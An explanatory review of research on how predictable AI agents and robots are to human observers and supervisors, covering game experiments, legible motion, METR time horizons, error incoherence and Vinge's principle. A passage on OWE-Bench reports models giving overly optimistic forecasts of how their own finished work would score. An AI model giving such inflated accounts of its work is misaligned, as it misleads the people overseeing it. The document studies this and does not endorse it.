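improvement = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

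The baseline is the accuracy of the best simple rule, such as repeating the last action or always predicting the most common one. An observer who only matches the baseline scores 0, and a perfect observer scores 1. An observer who predicts 97% of single frames correctly, against a baseline of 95%, scores 0.40. An observer who predicts 60% of maneuvers correctly, when four are equally likely and the baseline is therefore 25%, scores slightly higher, at 0.47, despite the much lower accuracy.

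Comparing people with machines requires a separate baseline for each. If a human driver adjusts the wheel in 20% of frames and a driving program does so in 5%, always predicting "the same again" scores 80% for the human and 95% for the program. The program looks 15 points easier to anticipate, but the improvement over the baseline is zero for both. When the baseline is this close to 100%, the improvement score also depends on a handful of frames, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate for changes are more reliable measures.

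The number of options also matters, because a random guess among equally likely options is right half the time with two, a quarter of the time with four and about 3% of the time with 36. Two agents doing the same task may have different numbers of options. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a simulated human share housework, but only the human can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off. The human has 14 types of action and the robot has 9, so a random guess would be right 7% of the time for the human and 11% for the robot. The forecasters in that study were language models, so their scores are not evidence about human observers, but the same imbalance would distort an experiment with human observers.

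### Choosing among four targets

StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time, offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had 20 experienced players watch a 16-minute recording in pairs and try to understand a player they believed was an AI but was really a human professional. There was so much to follow that they missed events that mattered to them.

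Some of the same researchers therefore built a much smaller game, described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). An AI controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, each containing one object. At every decision point it must attack one of the four objects. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends are damaged. The AI had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games, and during the experiment it always chose the option it rated highest, with no randomness.

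The observers were 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decision points, they clicked on the object they thought the AI would attack and explained why, then saw what it did. Their accuracy varied widely.

| Decision points | Situation | Share of correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only one enemy on the map | Nearly 100% |
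| 2, 3 and 13 | At point 3, the only enemy was a tank | At least 75% of people who saw no explanations |
| 4 | An enemy tank threatened a friend, but the AI attacked a fort | 15% to 23% |
| 10 and 12 | The AI chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | At most 25% in every group |

(The range for point 4 reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which reports that 77% of people were wrong but also that only 19 were right.)

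The 25% expected from guessing randomly among four objects is a poor baseline for this game, because the AI seems never to have attacked a friend when an enemy was available. An observer who knew only that could have got points 3 and 5 right every time, so the high scores there required little insight. At point 10, the AI was choosing among three large forts, so picking one at random would have been right a third of the time. Observers did worse because they had a definite but wrong idea of what the AI would do.

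Point 4 shows where such ideas came from. The AI had only four options, but most observers predicted its choice wrongly because they expected it to reason like a person. Many thought it would attack the tank because the tank was weak or threatened a friend, which is how a human player might well have reasoned. But the AI ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, probably because none of the six kinds of reward it had trained on was for damaging tanks.

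People also did not improve over the session, although they saw the right answer after every forecast. But a modest improvement would have been difficult to detect, because everyone faced the same decisions and some were far harder than others. Fourteen examples may also be too few to learn from.

### Understanding the agent without predicting it

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help people forecast the AI's decisions. They randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions. One group saw saliency maps, which color each object according to how much the AI's estimates would change if that object were different. Another saw reward bars, which divide the points the AI predicts for each option into types, such as points for destroying enemy forts. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither. The explanations appeared only after each forecast, so they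 could help only with forecasts of later decisions.

At the end, people described how the AI made its choices, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four basic facts, such as that the AI tried to maximize its score. People who had seen both kinds of explanation got significantly higher grades than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but they were not better overall at predicting what the AI would do.

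One reason is that the explanations helped in some situations and hurt in others. Reward bars showed that the AI gave little weight to tanks, and 68% of the few people who got point 4 right had seen the bars. But at point 10, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. At points 6, 9 and 11, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw neither did best. At point 6, one person with no explanations correctly predicted the target by picking the enemy with the least health, while another with both explanations tried to weigh the AI's own health, friend-or-enemy status and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

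This burden could grow quickly with the number of options. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) note in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, that four options required 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. At the same rate, a game with 36 options would need 216 bars and 1,080 maps. The researchers doubt that their results would apply to a game like StarCraft.

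### Right idea, wrong square

In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) tried a larger set of options. Their game resembles tic-tac-toe, but the board has 36 squares and the first player to get four in a row wins. After watching an AI play three games, 86 people predicted four of its moves in another game. Only 10 got the first move right, 3 the second and 3 the third, but 80 got the fourth.

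The fourth move was easy to predict because it won the game. People understood more than their low scores on the second and third moves suggest. Both moves gave the AI three pieces toward a winning row, and most people seem to have grasped that it was building one. On the second move, 62% chose the same square, which was among the AI's top four choices but wasn't its top choice. On the third, 44% chose E2, but the AI played G2 and then won with E2 on its next turn. If people had been asked which squares the AI would take in its next two moves, that 44% would have got one of them right.

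Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on how highly the AI itself rated the square that the observer chose:

loss in value = V(AI's choice) − V(observer's forecast)

Here V is the AI's estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing if it plays that square. A correct forecast has a loss of zero. On the first move, the AI's two favorite squares were almost tied, at 0.212 and 0.201, so forecasting the second instead of the first gives a loss of only 0.011. On the second move, the gap between the top two was about four times as large. A simpler version counts how far down the AI's ranking the forecast square is. The researchers turned these ranks into school grades, with an A for any of the top four squares. Almost all of the second and third forecasts had been scored as wrong, but with these grades almost all of the same forecasts were scored as good.

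The researchers also applied partial credit to the tank experiment and still found no difference in prediction between the groups given different explanations (p = 0.59 by rank and 0.87 by value). Partial credit would be hard to use for measuring a predictability gap, because a human player has no table of values for every square. One solution would be to rate both players' moves with the same independent game program, but the score would then partly measure how well each player agrees with that program.

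Another approach is to group similar actions before scoring, but researchers have to decide what counts as similar. In basketball, a short jump shot looks much like a long one but is worth two points, the same as a dunk. A defender might care more about how the shot looks, and a coach about its point value. For someone supervising a machine, it usually makes sense to group actions by their consequences, since confusing two harmless actions doesn't matter much.

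### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. A robot's motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. If ξ is the motion and G is the goal, predictable motion maximizes P(ξ | G) and legible motion maximizes P(G | ξ).

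The two are linked by Bayes' rule, but improving one can worsen the other. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together. People expect efficient movement, so a straight reach is the most predictable, but its beginning looks almost the same for either cup. Swinging out to the left is odd but reveals the goal. The probabilities below are invented, and the observer starts with no idea which cup is the goal.

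| Start of the movement | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Observer's belief that the goal is the left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Swings out to the left | 10% | 1% | 91% |

An observer would predict the arm's path more accurately from the straight reach, but would predict more accurately from the swing which cup the robot will pick up. So changing how a robot moves can make its behavior easier to anticipate at one level of detail and harder at another.

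Whether predictable motion conflicts with legible motion depends on the layout. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor where the efficient path to one end rules out the other end as the destination, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible.

Experiments with people confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, as Dragan and colleagues had expected from their mathematics. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerating a robot's movements made its goal easier to recognize, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the movements became confusing and people grew less confident that they knew the goal. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested people working alongside a robot and found that legible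 motion led to smoother teamwork than predictable motion.

This matters for supervisors because they often don't know a robot's immediate goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that typical planning software favors short, efficient paths, which are easy to predict only if the observer already knows the goal. Knowing the goal isn't always enough, because a robot can still jitter or suddenly change its route. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes measuring predictability as the average log-probability per step that an observer would assign to the robot's actual path. That average depends on how long a step is, so comparing a robot with a person would require using the same steps for both.

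### Does fine control widen the gap?

How finely behavior is divided into actions may matter. Two drivers who want to reach the same exit will probably make similar lane changes, whether they are people or machines, but their small steering movements may differ much more. Observers know from experience how fast a person can react and what kind of movement feels comfortable, and a machine needn't share those limits. If so, forecasts of plans should be about equally good for people and machines, while forecasts of individual movements should be worse for machines.

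But the gap could also shrink at the finest level, because hardly anyone may be able to predict which square either an AI or a person will take. The two scores would then be equally poor, and the gap might be largest for actions of intermediate size, such as maneuvers. Both arguments are conjectures.

The experiments on games don't show which of them is right. Observers didn't predict a human player's behavior in either the tank game or the 36-square game, and the two games differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the number of options. Kandul and colleagues' spacecraft task required fine control, but observers predicted only the landing.

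Researchers also often simplify the choices before asking for forecasts. Anderson and colleagues describe a driving study in which Huang, Held and colleagues asked people to choose among four maneuvers, such as slowing down or merging behind another car. They also describe a StarCraft experiment in which Madumal, Miller and colleagues offered a short list of actions. This makes the forecasts manageable but leaves out the fine-grained choices that the claim is about.

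A direct test could use recordings of people and machines driving the same route. Observers would forecast each driver's next steering input, next maneuver and destination, and the researchers would score every forecast against a baseline for that driver. If forecasts improved on the baseline less for machines than for people, and this gap were larger for steering inputs than for maneuvers, that would be evidence that fine control makes machines harder to anticipate.

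## Do forecasts of machines decay faster over long tasks?

If observers are slightly worse at forecasting each step of a task for a machine than for a person, they could be much worse at forecasting the machine's exact path over the whole task, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. This calculation is a poor way to estimate how well they can forecast outcomes, which supervisors usually care about more. No study seems to have had the same observers forecast both people and machines over tasks of different lengths, so the evidence below concerns either machines or people alone.

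### How small errors multiply

Suppose an observer predicts each step correctly with probability a, independently of the other predictions. The chance of predicting a whole path of n steps is then aⁿ. The table uses invented values of a, 0.95 for predicting a person and 0.90 for predicting a machine.

| Steps | Whole path foreseen, person | Whole path foreseen, machine | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
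|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 1.3 | 18 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 25 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 | 24 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 15 | 7 |

The ratio keeps growing, but the difference, or predictability gap, peaks at about 26 points after 13 steps. It then shrinks because hardly anyone can predict 50 steps by either agent.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose an observer understands a robot's plan on nine trips out of ten, foreseeing every step of those trips and none of the tenth. The observer is right about 90% of steps, as in the table, but also foresees 90% of whole paths of any length. A single difficult step can also matter more than the length of the path. In Anderson and colleagues' tank game, at most 23% of observers foresaw the AI's choice at the fourth decision point, so no more than 23% could have foreseen the whole sequence.

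Outcomes can be much easier to foresee than paths. A robot can clear five objects from a table in 120 different orders, but every order ends with an empty table. Feedback also makes behavior easier to forecast, because an agent that notices a mistake can return to its expected route. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of leaving that route at each step and, once off it, a 50% chance of returning at each step. After 20 steps, it has about an 83% chance of being on the route. A person with a 5% chance of leaving and the same chance of returning has about a 91% chance. The gap of about 8 points does not grow if the task runs longer.

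Recovery of this kind seems important in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of tasks AI can complete mainly to its being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

But an early mistake can also make matters worse by pushing an agent into situations unlike those it trained on. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a flight with a tight connection. The choice looks reasonable when the user approves it, but it limits the rest of the trip. The paper argues that people can't reliably work out such consequences in their heads, though it doesn't test this.

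### Plans built to be foreseen

A robot can also choose its first actions so that people can guess the rest. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. They measure this as

P(remaining actions | starting point, goal, first t actions)

Legible motion reveals a goal that the observer doesn't know. Here the observer already knows that the robot will visit every target on a map, but not in what order. In one of the paper's examples, the shortest route begins at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot begins at target 1, people can easily guess that it will continue 2, 3, 4, 5.

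To find such plans, the researchers assumed that people expect short routes and that the probability they give a route falls exponentially with its length:

P(route) ∝ e^(−β × length)

A higher β means people expect the robot to be more efficient. Suppose β is 1 and the robot's first move leaves two routes to the finish, with lengths of 10 and 10.2. An observer would give the shorter route a probability of only 55%. If a different first move leaves routes of 10 and 13, the probability rises to 95%. The robot may therefore take a longer route overall so that there is only one sensible way to finish.

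In an online experiment, 200 people forecast the routes of three robots, after the researchers excluded 42 others who failed attention checks. One robot planned for observers who had seen no targets visited, so it took the shortest route. The other two planned for observers who had seen one and two visits, respectively. Each participant saw zero, one or two visits before forecasting the rest. The researchers scored each forecast by the number of changes needed to turn it into the actual order of visits.

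People forecast best when they saw as many visits as the robot had planned for. All the relevant differences were statistically significant, except that people who saw two visits did not forecast the robot that planned for two clearly better than the robot that planned for one. The probabilities from the researchers' formula correlated at 0.87 with people's actual accuracy.

Seeing more of the robot's plan did not always improve people's forecasts. When the robot took the shortest route, people who had seen it visit two targets did not predict the order of the remaining targets significantly better than people who had seen it visit one, even though they had fewer left to order.

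The benefit may be smaller in ordinary settings, because the researchers picked 15 layouts where they expected planning for the observer to make a large difference. The odd first moves also annoyed people. Participants who saw two visits liked the robot that planned for one visit at least as much as the robot that planned for two. One person who had seen fewer than two visits wrote that the robot that planned for two visits "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

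Fisac and colleagues then tested 14 people in a room with a real robot. The robot visited five targets, and each participant had to steer a toy robot to the last three before the real one reached them. Participants succeeded more often when the robot planned for an observer who had seen one visit than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the robot that planned for an observer. Nobody forecast a human's route in either experiment, so the results show how to make a machine easier to anticipate over several steps, but not whether it was harder to anticipate than a person.

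### Are people harder to predict when they have longer to go?

The best recent evidence on people comes from *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which combined data from 1,392 people who repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid better on average. In each game, the experimenters dictated the first four choices to control what people knew about each machine. People then made either one free choice or six.

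The researchers trained several neural networks to predict the first free choice. In each person's first game, the networks were right 82.8% of the time on average when one choice remained and 75.3% when six remained. A standard formula with only three adjustable numbers did better, at 88.1% and 76.7%, perhaps because so few first games were available for training the networks. In the full dataset, networks that were also given the player's identity were right 81.9% of the time with one choice left and 75.9% with six.

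The likely reason is that people explore more when they can use what they learn. Trying the machine that looks worse is pointless on the last choice, but it may lead to better choices if five more follow. Some of the remaining variation may not be random, because the researchers did not record where people were looking or whether they were bored.

The horizon in this experiment is the number of choices a person has left, not how far ahead the networks were predicting. They predicted the very next choice in both cases. Human observers might not predict as well as the networks or show the same pattern.

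In one further analysis, a network saw only the four dictated choices and their rewards, then had to forecast all six free choices without learning what the person did in between. Its forecasts were least accurate for the early choices and generally improved for the later ones. People may settle on one option once they have finished exploring, which would make their later choices easier to predict than their early ones. Forecasts of people's individual actions therefore don't always get worse with distance.

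### How long are the tasks that AI agents can finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" in another sense. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can complete a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

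Even experts have struggled to forecast how fast the horizon would grow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too conservative. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

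The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

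The horizons are also a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular person's project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A manager who used the benchmark to decide what to delegate could be far too optimistic.

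Task length can be a poor guide to difficulty within the benchmark too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, though difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range.

### An unreliable agent can be easy to forecast

An agent that often fails can still be predictable. METR found that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

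An observer who knew only the length of these tasks could do little better than guess. If they also knew which third each task belonged to, they would be right nearly every time on two of the thirds and at least half the time on the other, for an overall accuracy of about 83% or more. This figure is approximate because METR normally runs each task only six times, too few to show that an agent would always succeed.

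These results are also evidence against simple compounding, because what a task required mattered much more than its length alone would suggest. If GPT-5 had the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of work, it would have close to a 50% chance of completing any task near its horizon. It would then succeed in all six runs on only about one such task in 64.

Longer tasks can even be easier to forecast, because the agent nearly always fails them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, on tasks lengthened in stages. The table gives results for embodied tasks, in which an agent acts through a body. The accuracy of always making the same guess is calculated from the published success rates.

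| Task length | GPT-5-mini's success rate | Accuracy of guessing the commoner outcome | Claude Sonnet 4's success rate | Accuracy of guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 59% | 26% | 74% |
| Third | 26% | 74% | 11% | 89% |
| Longest | 7% | 93% | 4% | 96% |

Both models became steadily less reliable as tasks got longer, but an observer who knew their success rates could forecast the outcomes of the longest tasks as accurately as those of the shortest. Tasks of intermediate length were the hardest to forecast. A supervisor who knows the success rates would know not to give these models the longest tasks.

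### Do long runs fail more randomly?

If an agent makes the same mistake every time, an observer can learn to expect it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the errors of AI models follow such a pattern. They ran each question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here means the share of the total error that comes from variance.

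Suppose two agents each get a four-option question wrong 80% of the time. When the first agent fails, it always picks the same wrong answer, while the second is equally likely to pick any of the three. An observer can predict "wrong" for either agent and be right 80% of the time. Predicting the exact answer also works 80% of the time for the first agent, but only about 27% of the time for the second. This kind of incoherence therefore makes it harder to predict how an agent will fail, but not necessarily whether it will.

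The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the errors in attempts with more reasoning than usual than in shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same. This was also true of programming attempts with more actions than usual.

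*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between long reasoning and scattered errors could come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but it matters less for an observer, since unusually long reasoning would still be a sign of scattered errors.

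Other critics object to the measure itself. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, even though it almost never makes mistakes. The post mainly disputes the paper's claims about larger models and future superintelligence, and accepts that the researchers could honestly have reported the result on task length. In replies to the post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, but defended the task-length result as extremely robust. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Some of these might be easier to foresee than others.

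Hägele and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. One commenter on RobertM's post notes that humans also make more mistakes on complex tasks, so their errors might become more scattered too. The result suggests that forecasts of a machine's exact mistakes get worse over long tasks, but it gives no reason to expect them to get worse faster than forecasts of a person's.

When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. An agent that sends emails or moves objects usually can't combine attempts this way, because it can't undo its first one.

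### Can anyone see a failure coming?

No published study seems to have asked people to watch an AI agent partway through a long task and forecast whether it would succeed. The closest evidence comes from automatic signals and from models that forecast their own results.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recommends forecasting at each step whether the agent will eventually succeed, instead of judging whether its current action is correct. Long tasks often have many valid solutions, so an unexpected step isn't necessarily a mistake.

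Early warnings may not help much, however. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked models' uncertainty while agents carried out long research tasks, and found that early uncertainty did not predict failure. Agents often change direction partway through, so one that seems lost may start a better search and succeed, or one that seems confident may later go wrong. A supervisor watching the early steps would also have trouble predicting failure for this reason.

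Seeing the whole run doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, AI models read the logs of their own finished runs and forecast how their work would score on hidden tests. The instructions mentioned the hidden tests and asked for the main risk, but every model was too optimistic on average, by 13 to 40 points. The models were poor at judging whether what they had built would work in cases they hadn't seen. Distance between forecast and behavior didn't cause these errors, because the work was already complete.

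*AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs. The agents tended to overestimate, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. A manager who adds a margin to these agents' estimates, as they might with a colleague's, would therefore tend to make them less accurate.

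## Can people anticipate an agent that is better than they are?

A chess novice watching a grandmaster play another novice will guess many of the moves wrong but can be almost certain who will win. The same applies when the stronger player is a machine, so machines might become harder to anticipate as they overtake people. Almost all the evidence comes from board games, and none of it directly compares how well the same observers forecast people and machines of equal strength.

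### The story nobody could write

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, helped turn this into a general claim. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

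The observer can still forecast the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer toward winning positions. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as an agent gets more capable, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

The essay illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to do much better.

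If Deep Blue plays a move that an observer thought very unlikely, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks.

### What the argument leaves open

Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. This doesn't rule out predicting most of them. An observer could predict most of a champion's moves and still play far worse. If the observer has an independent 90% chance of predicting each move, the chance of predicting all 40 moves of a game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The observer would be wrong about four moves per game on average, and if they would blunder in those positions, the champion will win nearly every game.

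Many strong moves are easy to predict. A chess player in check may have only one legal reply, and a player who has just lost a piece will usually capture one in return if possible. In Koujalgi and colleagues' 36-square game, nearly everyone predicted the AI's winning move, though hardly anyone had predicted the moves that set it up.

That result also shows why forecasting is easier than playing. The observer sees a position that the stronger player has already created. A novice may spot the checkmate that a champion is about to deliver without knowing how to build such an attack. Accuracy in positions like these is weak evidence of how well the observer would play from the start.

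An observer who can't predict a player also isn't necessarily weaker than the player, because several moves may be equally good. Two equally strong players could choose different moves in such a position and each predict the other wrongly.

The principle also applies only to unaided observers. A reader's comment on Arbital's page points out that a person could, in theory, get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That would take far too long, but a second computer running the same program might manage it in time. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier neural networks that learned from the judgments of strong chess engines and reached grandmaster level without searching ahead. These networks are close to a working example of the original argument, because learning to imitate a strong player made them strong too.

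The argument applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses the example of former chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose moves an ordinary player can't foresee. By this argument, machines should be harder to anticipate than people only where the machines are better than the people they are compared with.

### Looking one step ahead

The argument shows that weaker observers must miss some moves, but not which ones. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a mechanism in which people facing a new game imagine only a few possible continuations ("fast") and barely look ahead when choosing each move ("flat").

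They tested this with 121 games related to tic-tac-toe, most of them new to the participants. In their model, a player scores each empty square by adding three terms:

value = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of opponent's line blocked) + 2^(closeness to the center)

Closeness runs from 0 to 1. A blocked line normally counts as half a piece shorter than it is, because people tend to favor attack over defense. The probability of choosing a square is proportional to e^value. For example, extending a line to three pieces instead of two raises the first term from 4 to 8, which makes the move about 55 times as likely, all else equal. The model does not account for the opponent's possible replies.

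Collins and colleagues compared this model with a random player and with an "expert" model that searches about five moves deep and evaluates the whole board. The expert's search settings came from people who had played one such game for hours, so the expert model represents an experienced human rather than a superhuman machine.

The watch-and-predict experiment had 314 participants, of whom 304 remained after quality checks. Each person watched videos of two first-time players in five games, plus tic-tac-toe. The video paused near the beginning, in the middle and near the end of each match. At each pause, the observer distributed five clicks among the empty squares to show where the player should move next and the observer's own confidence. This gave forecasts for 249 board positions.

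The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from the observers', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The one-step model was 0.15 closer than the expert model and 0.09 closer than the random one, so the expert model matched people's forecasts worse than random choice did. The expert model often put most of its probability on a few strong moves that look strange to a beginner. In other positions, it calculated that defeat was certain and spread its probability over almost every square.

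These observers watched only novice human players. They also said where a player *should* move, which may differ from where they thought the player would move. Applying the result to machines is an inference. If observers look one step ahead whoever is playing, they will miss moves whose benefits appear later, whether a machine or an experienced person makes them. Practice might help, and even first-time players seemed to look further ahead late in a game, when fewer squares remained.

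People could forecast outcomes reasonably well with shallow thinking. In a separate experiment, 238 people estimated who would win each game before anybody had played it. Across the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of optimal play, these estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in that result.

### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This fits the idea that observers undervalue moves with delayed benefits.

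Google, DeepMind's parent company at the time, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The figure is an estimate of what a person would do, not of what observers expected from AlphaGo. A commentator who knew that AlphaGo sometimes played strangely might have given the move a better chance. Google gave the same estimate for a move that Lee played in the fourth game, which he won, and both moves are memorable because they were unusual.

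The outcome was also hard to predict. AlphaGo won four of the five games, which Google says surprised everyone, including its own team. Observers can confidently predict the winner only if they know which player is stronger.

### Better, or just different?

Chess allows a much larger comparison, because websites hold records of millions of games between people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks trained to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when a version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. The best result for any version of Stockfish or Leela, two superhuman chess engines, was no higher. Searching ahead, which makes a chess program stronger, made Maia worse at predicting people's moves.

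*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version against both engines at several strengths. The table shows how often each program's preferred move matched the move a person had played.

| Human players | Stockfish, weakest setting | Stockfish, strongest setting | Leela, weakest version | Leela, strongest version | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36% | 37% | 40% | 40% | 52% |
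| Advanced | 38% | 40% | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| Master | 41% | 45% | 49% | 48% | 54% |

Because agreement is symmetric, these figures also give a rough idea of how well people could forecast an engine by human projection. If players in the "skilled" group had assumed that the strongest Stockfish would make the same move they did, they would have been right 37% of the time, and players in the "master" group 45% of the time. That is far better than picking a legal move at random, but it leaves most moves unforeseen. Real observers might do better if they asked what a stronger player would choose, or worse because these positions came from games between people and an engine's own games may look less familiar.

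The table also suggests that playing better is not the main reason engines' moves differ from people's, because weakening the engines did not make their moves more human. Stockfish's weakest setting matched people's moves slightly less often than its strongest, and the two versions of Leela matched them about equally often. An early Maia model trained on games by players rated 1100 matched the "skilled" group 51% of the time, so a machine can play much more like these people than a weakened engine does.

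Kandul and colleagues' spacecraft experiment also shows that a machine can be harder to anticipate without being better. The AI was harder to forecast than the human operator but landed no more often. A fuller test would ask the same observers to forecast a person, a Maia model and a weakened engine, all with the same chess rating. If strength were all that mattered, the three would be equally predictable. No published study seems to have tried this.

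Even the best models fail to predict many human moves. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves in a standard test, which excluded positions after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept the rushed moves and trained two otherwise similar models, only one of which received information about time. This information improved accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.4 points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

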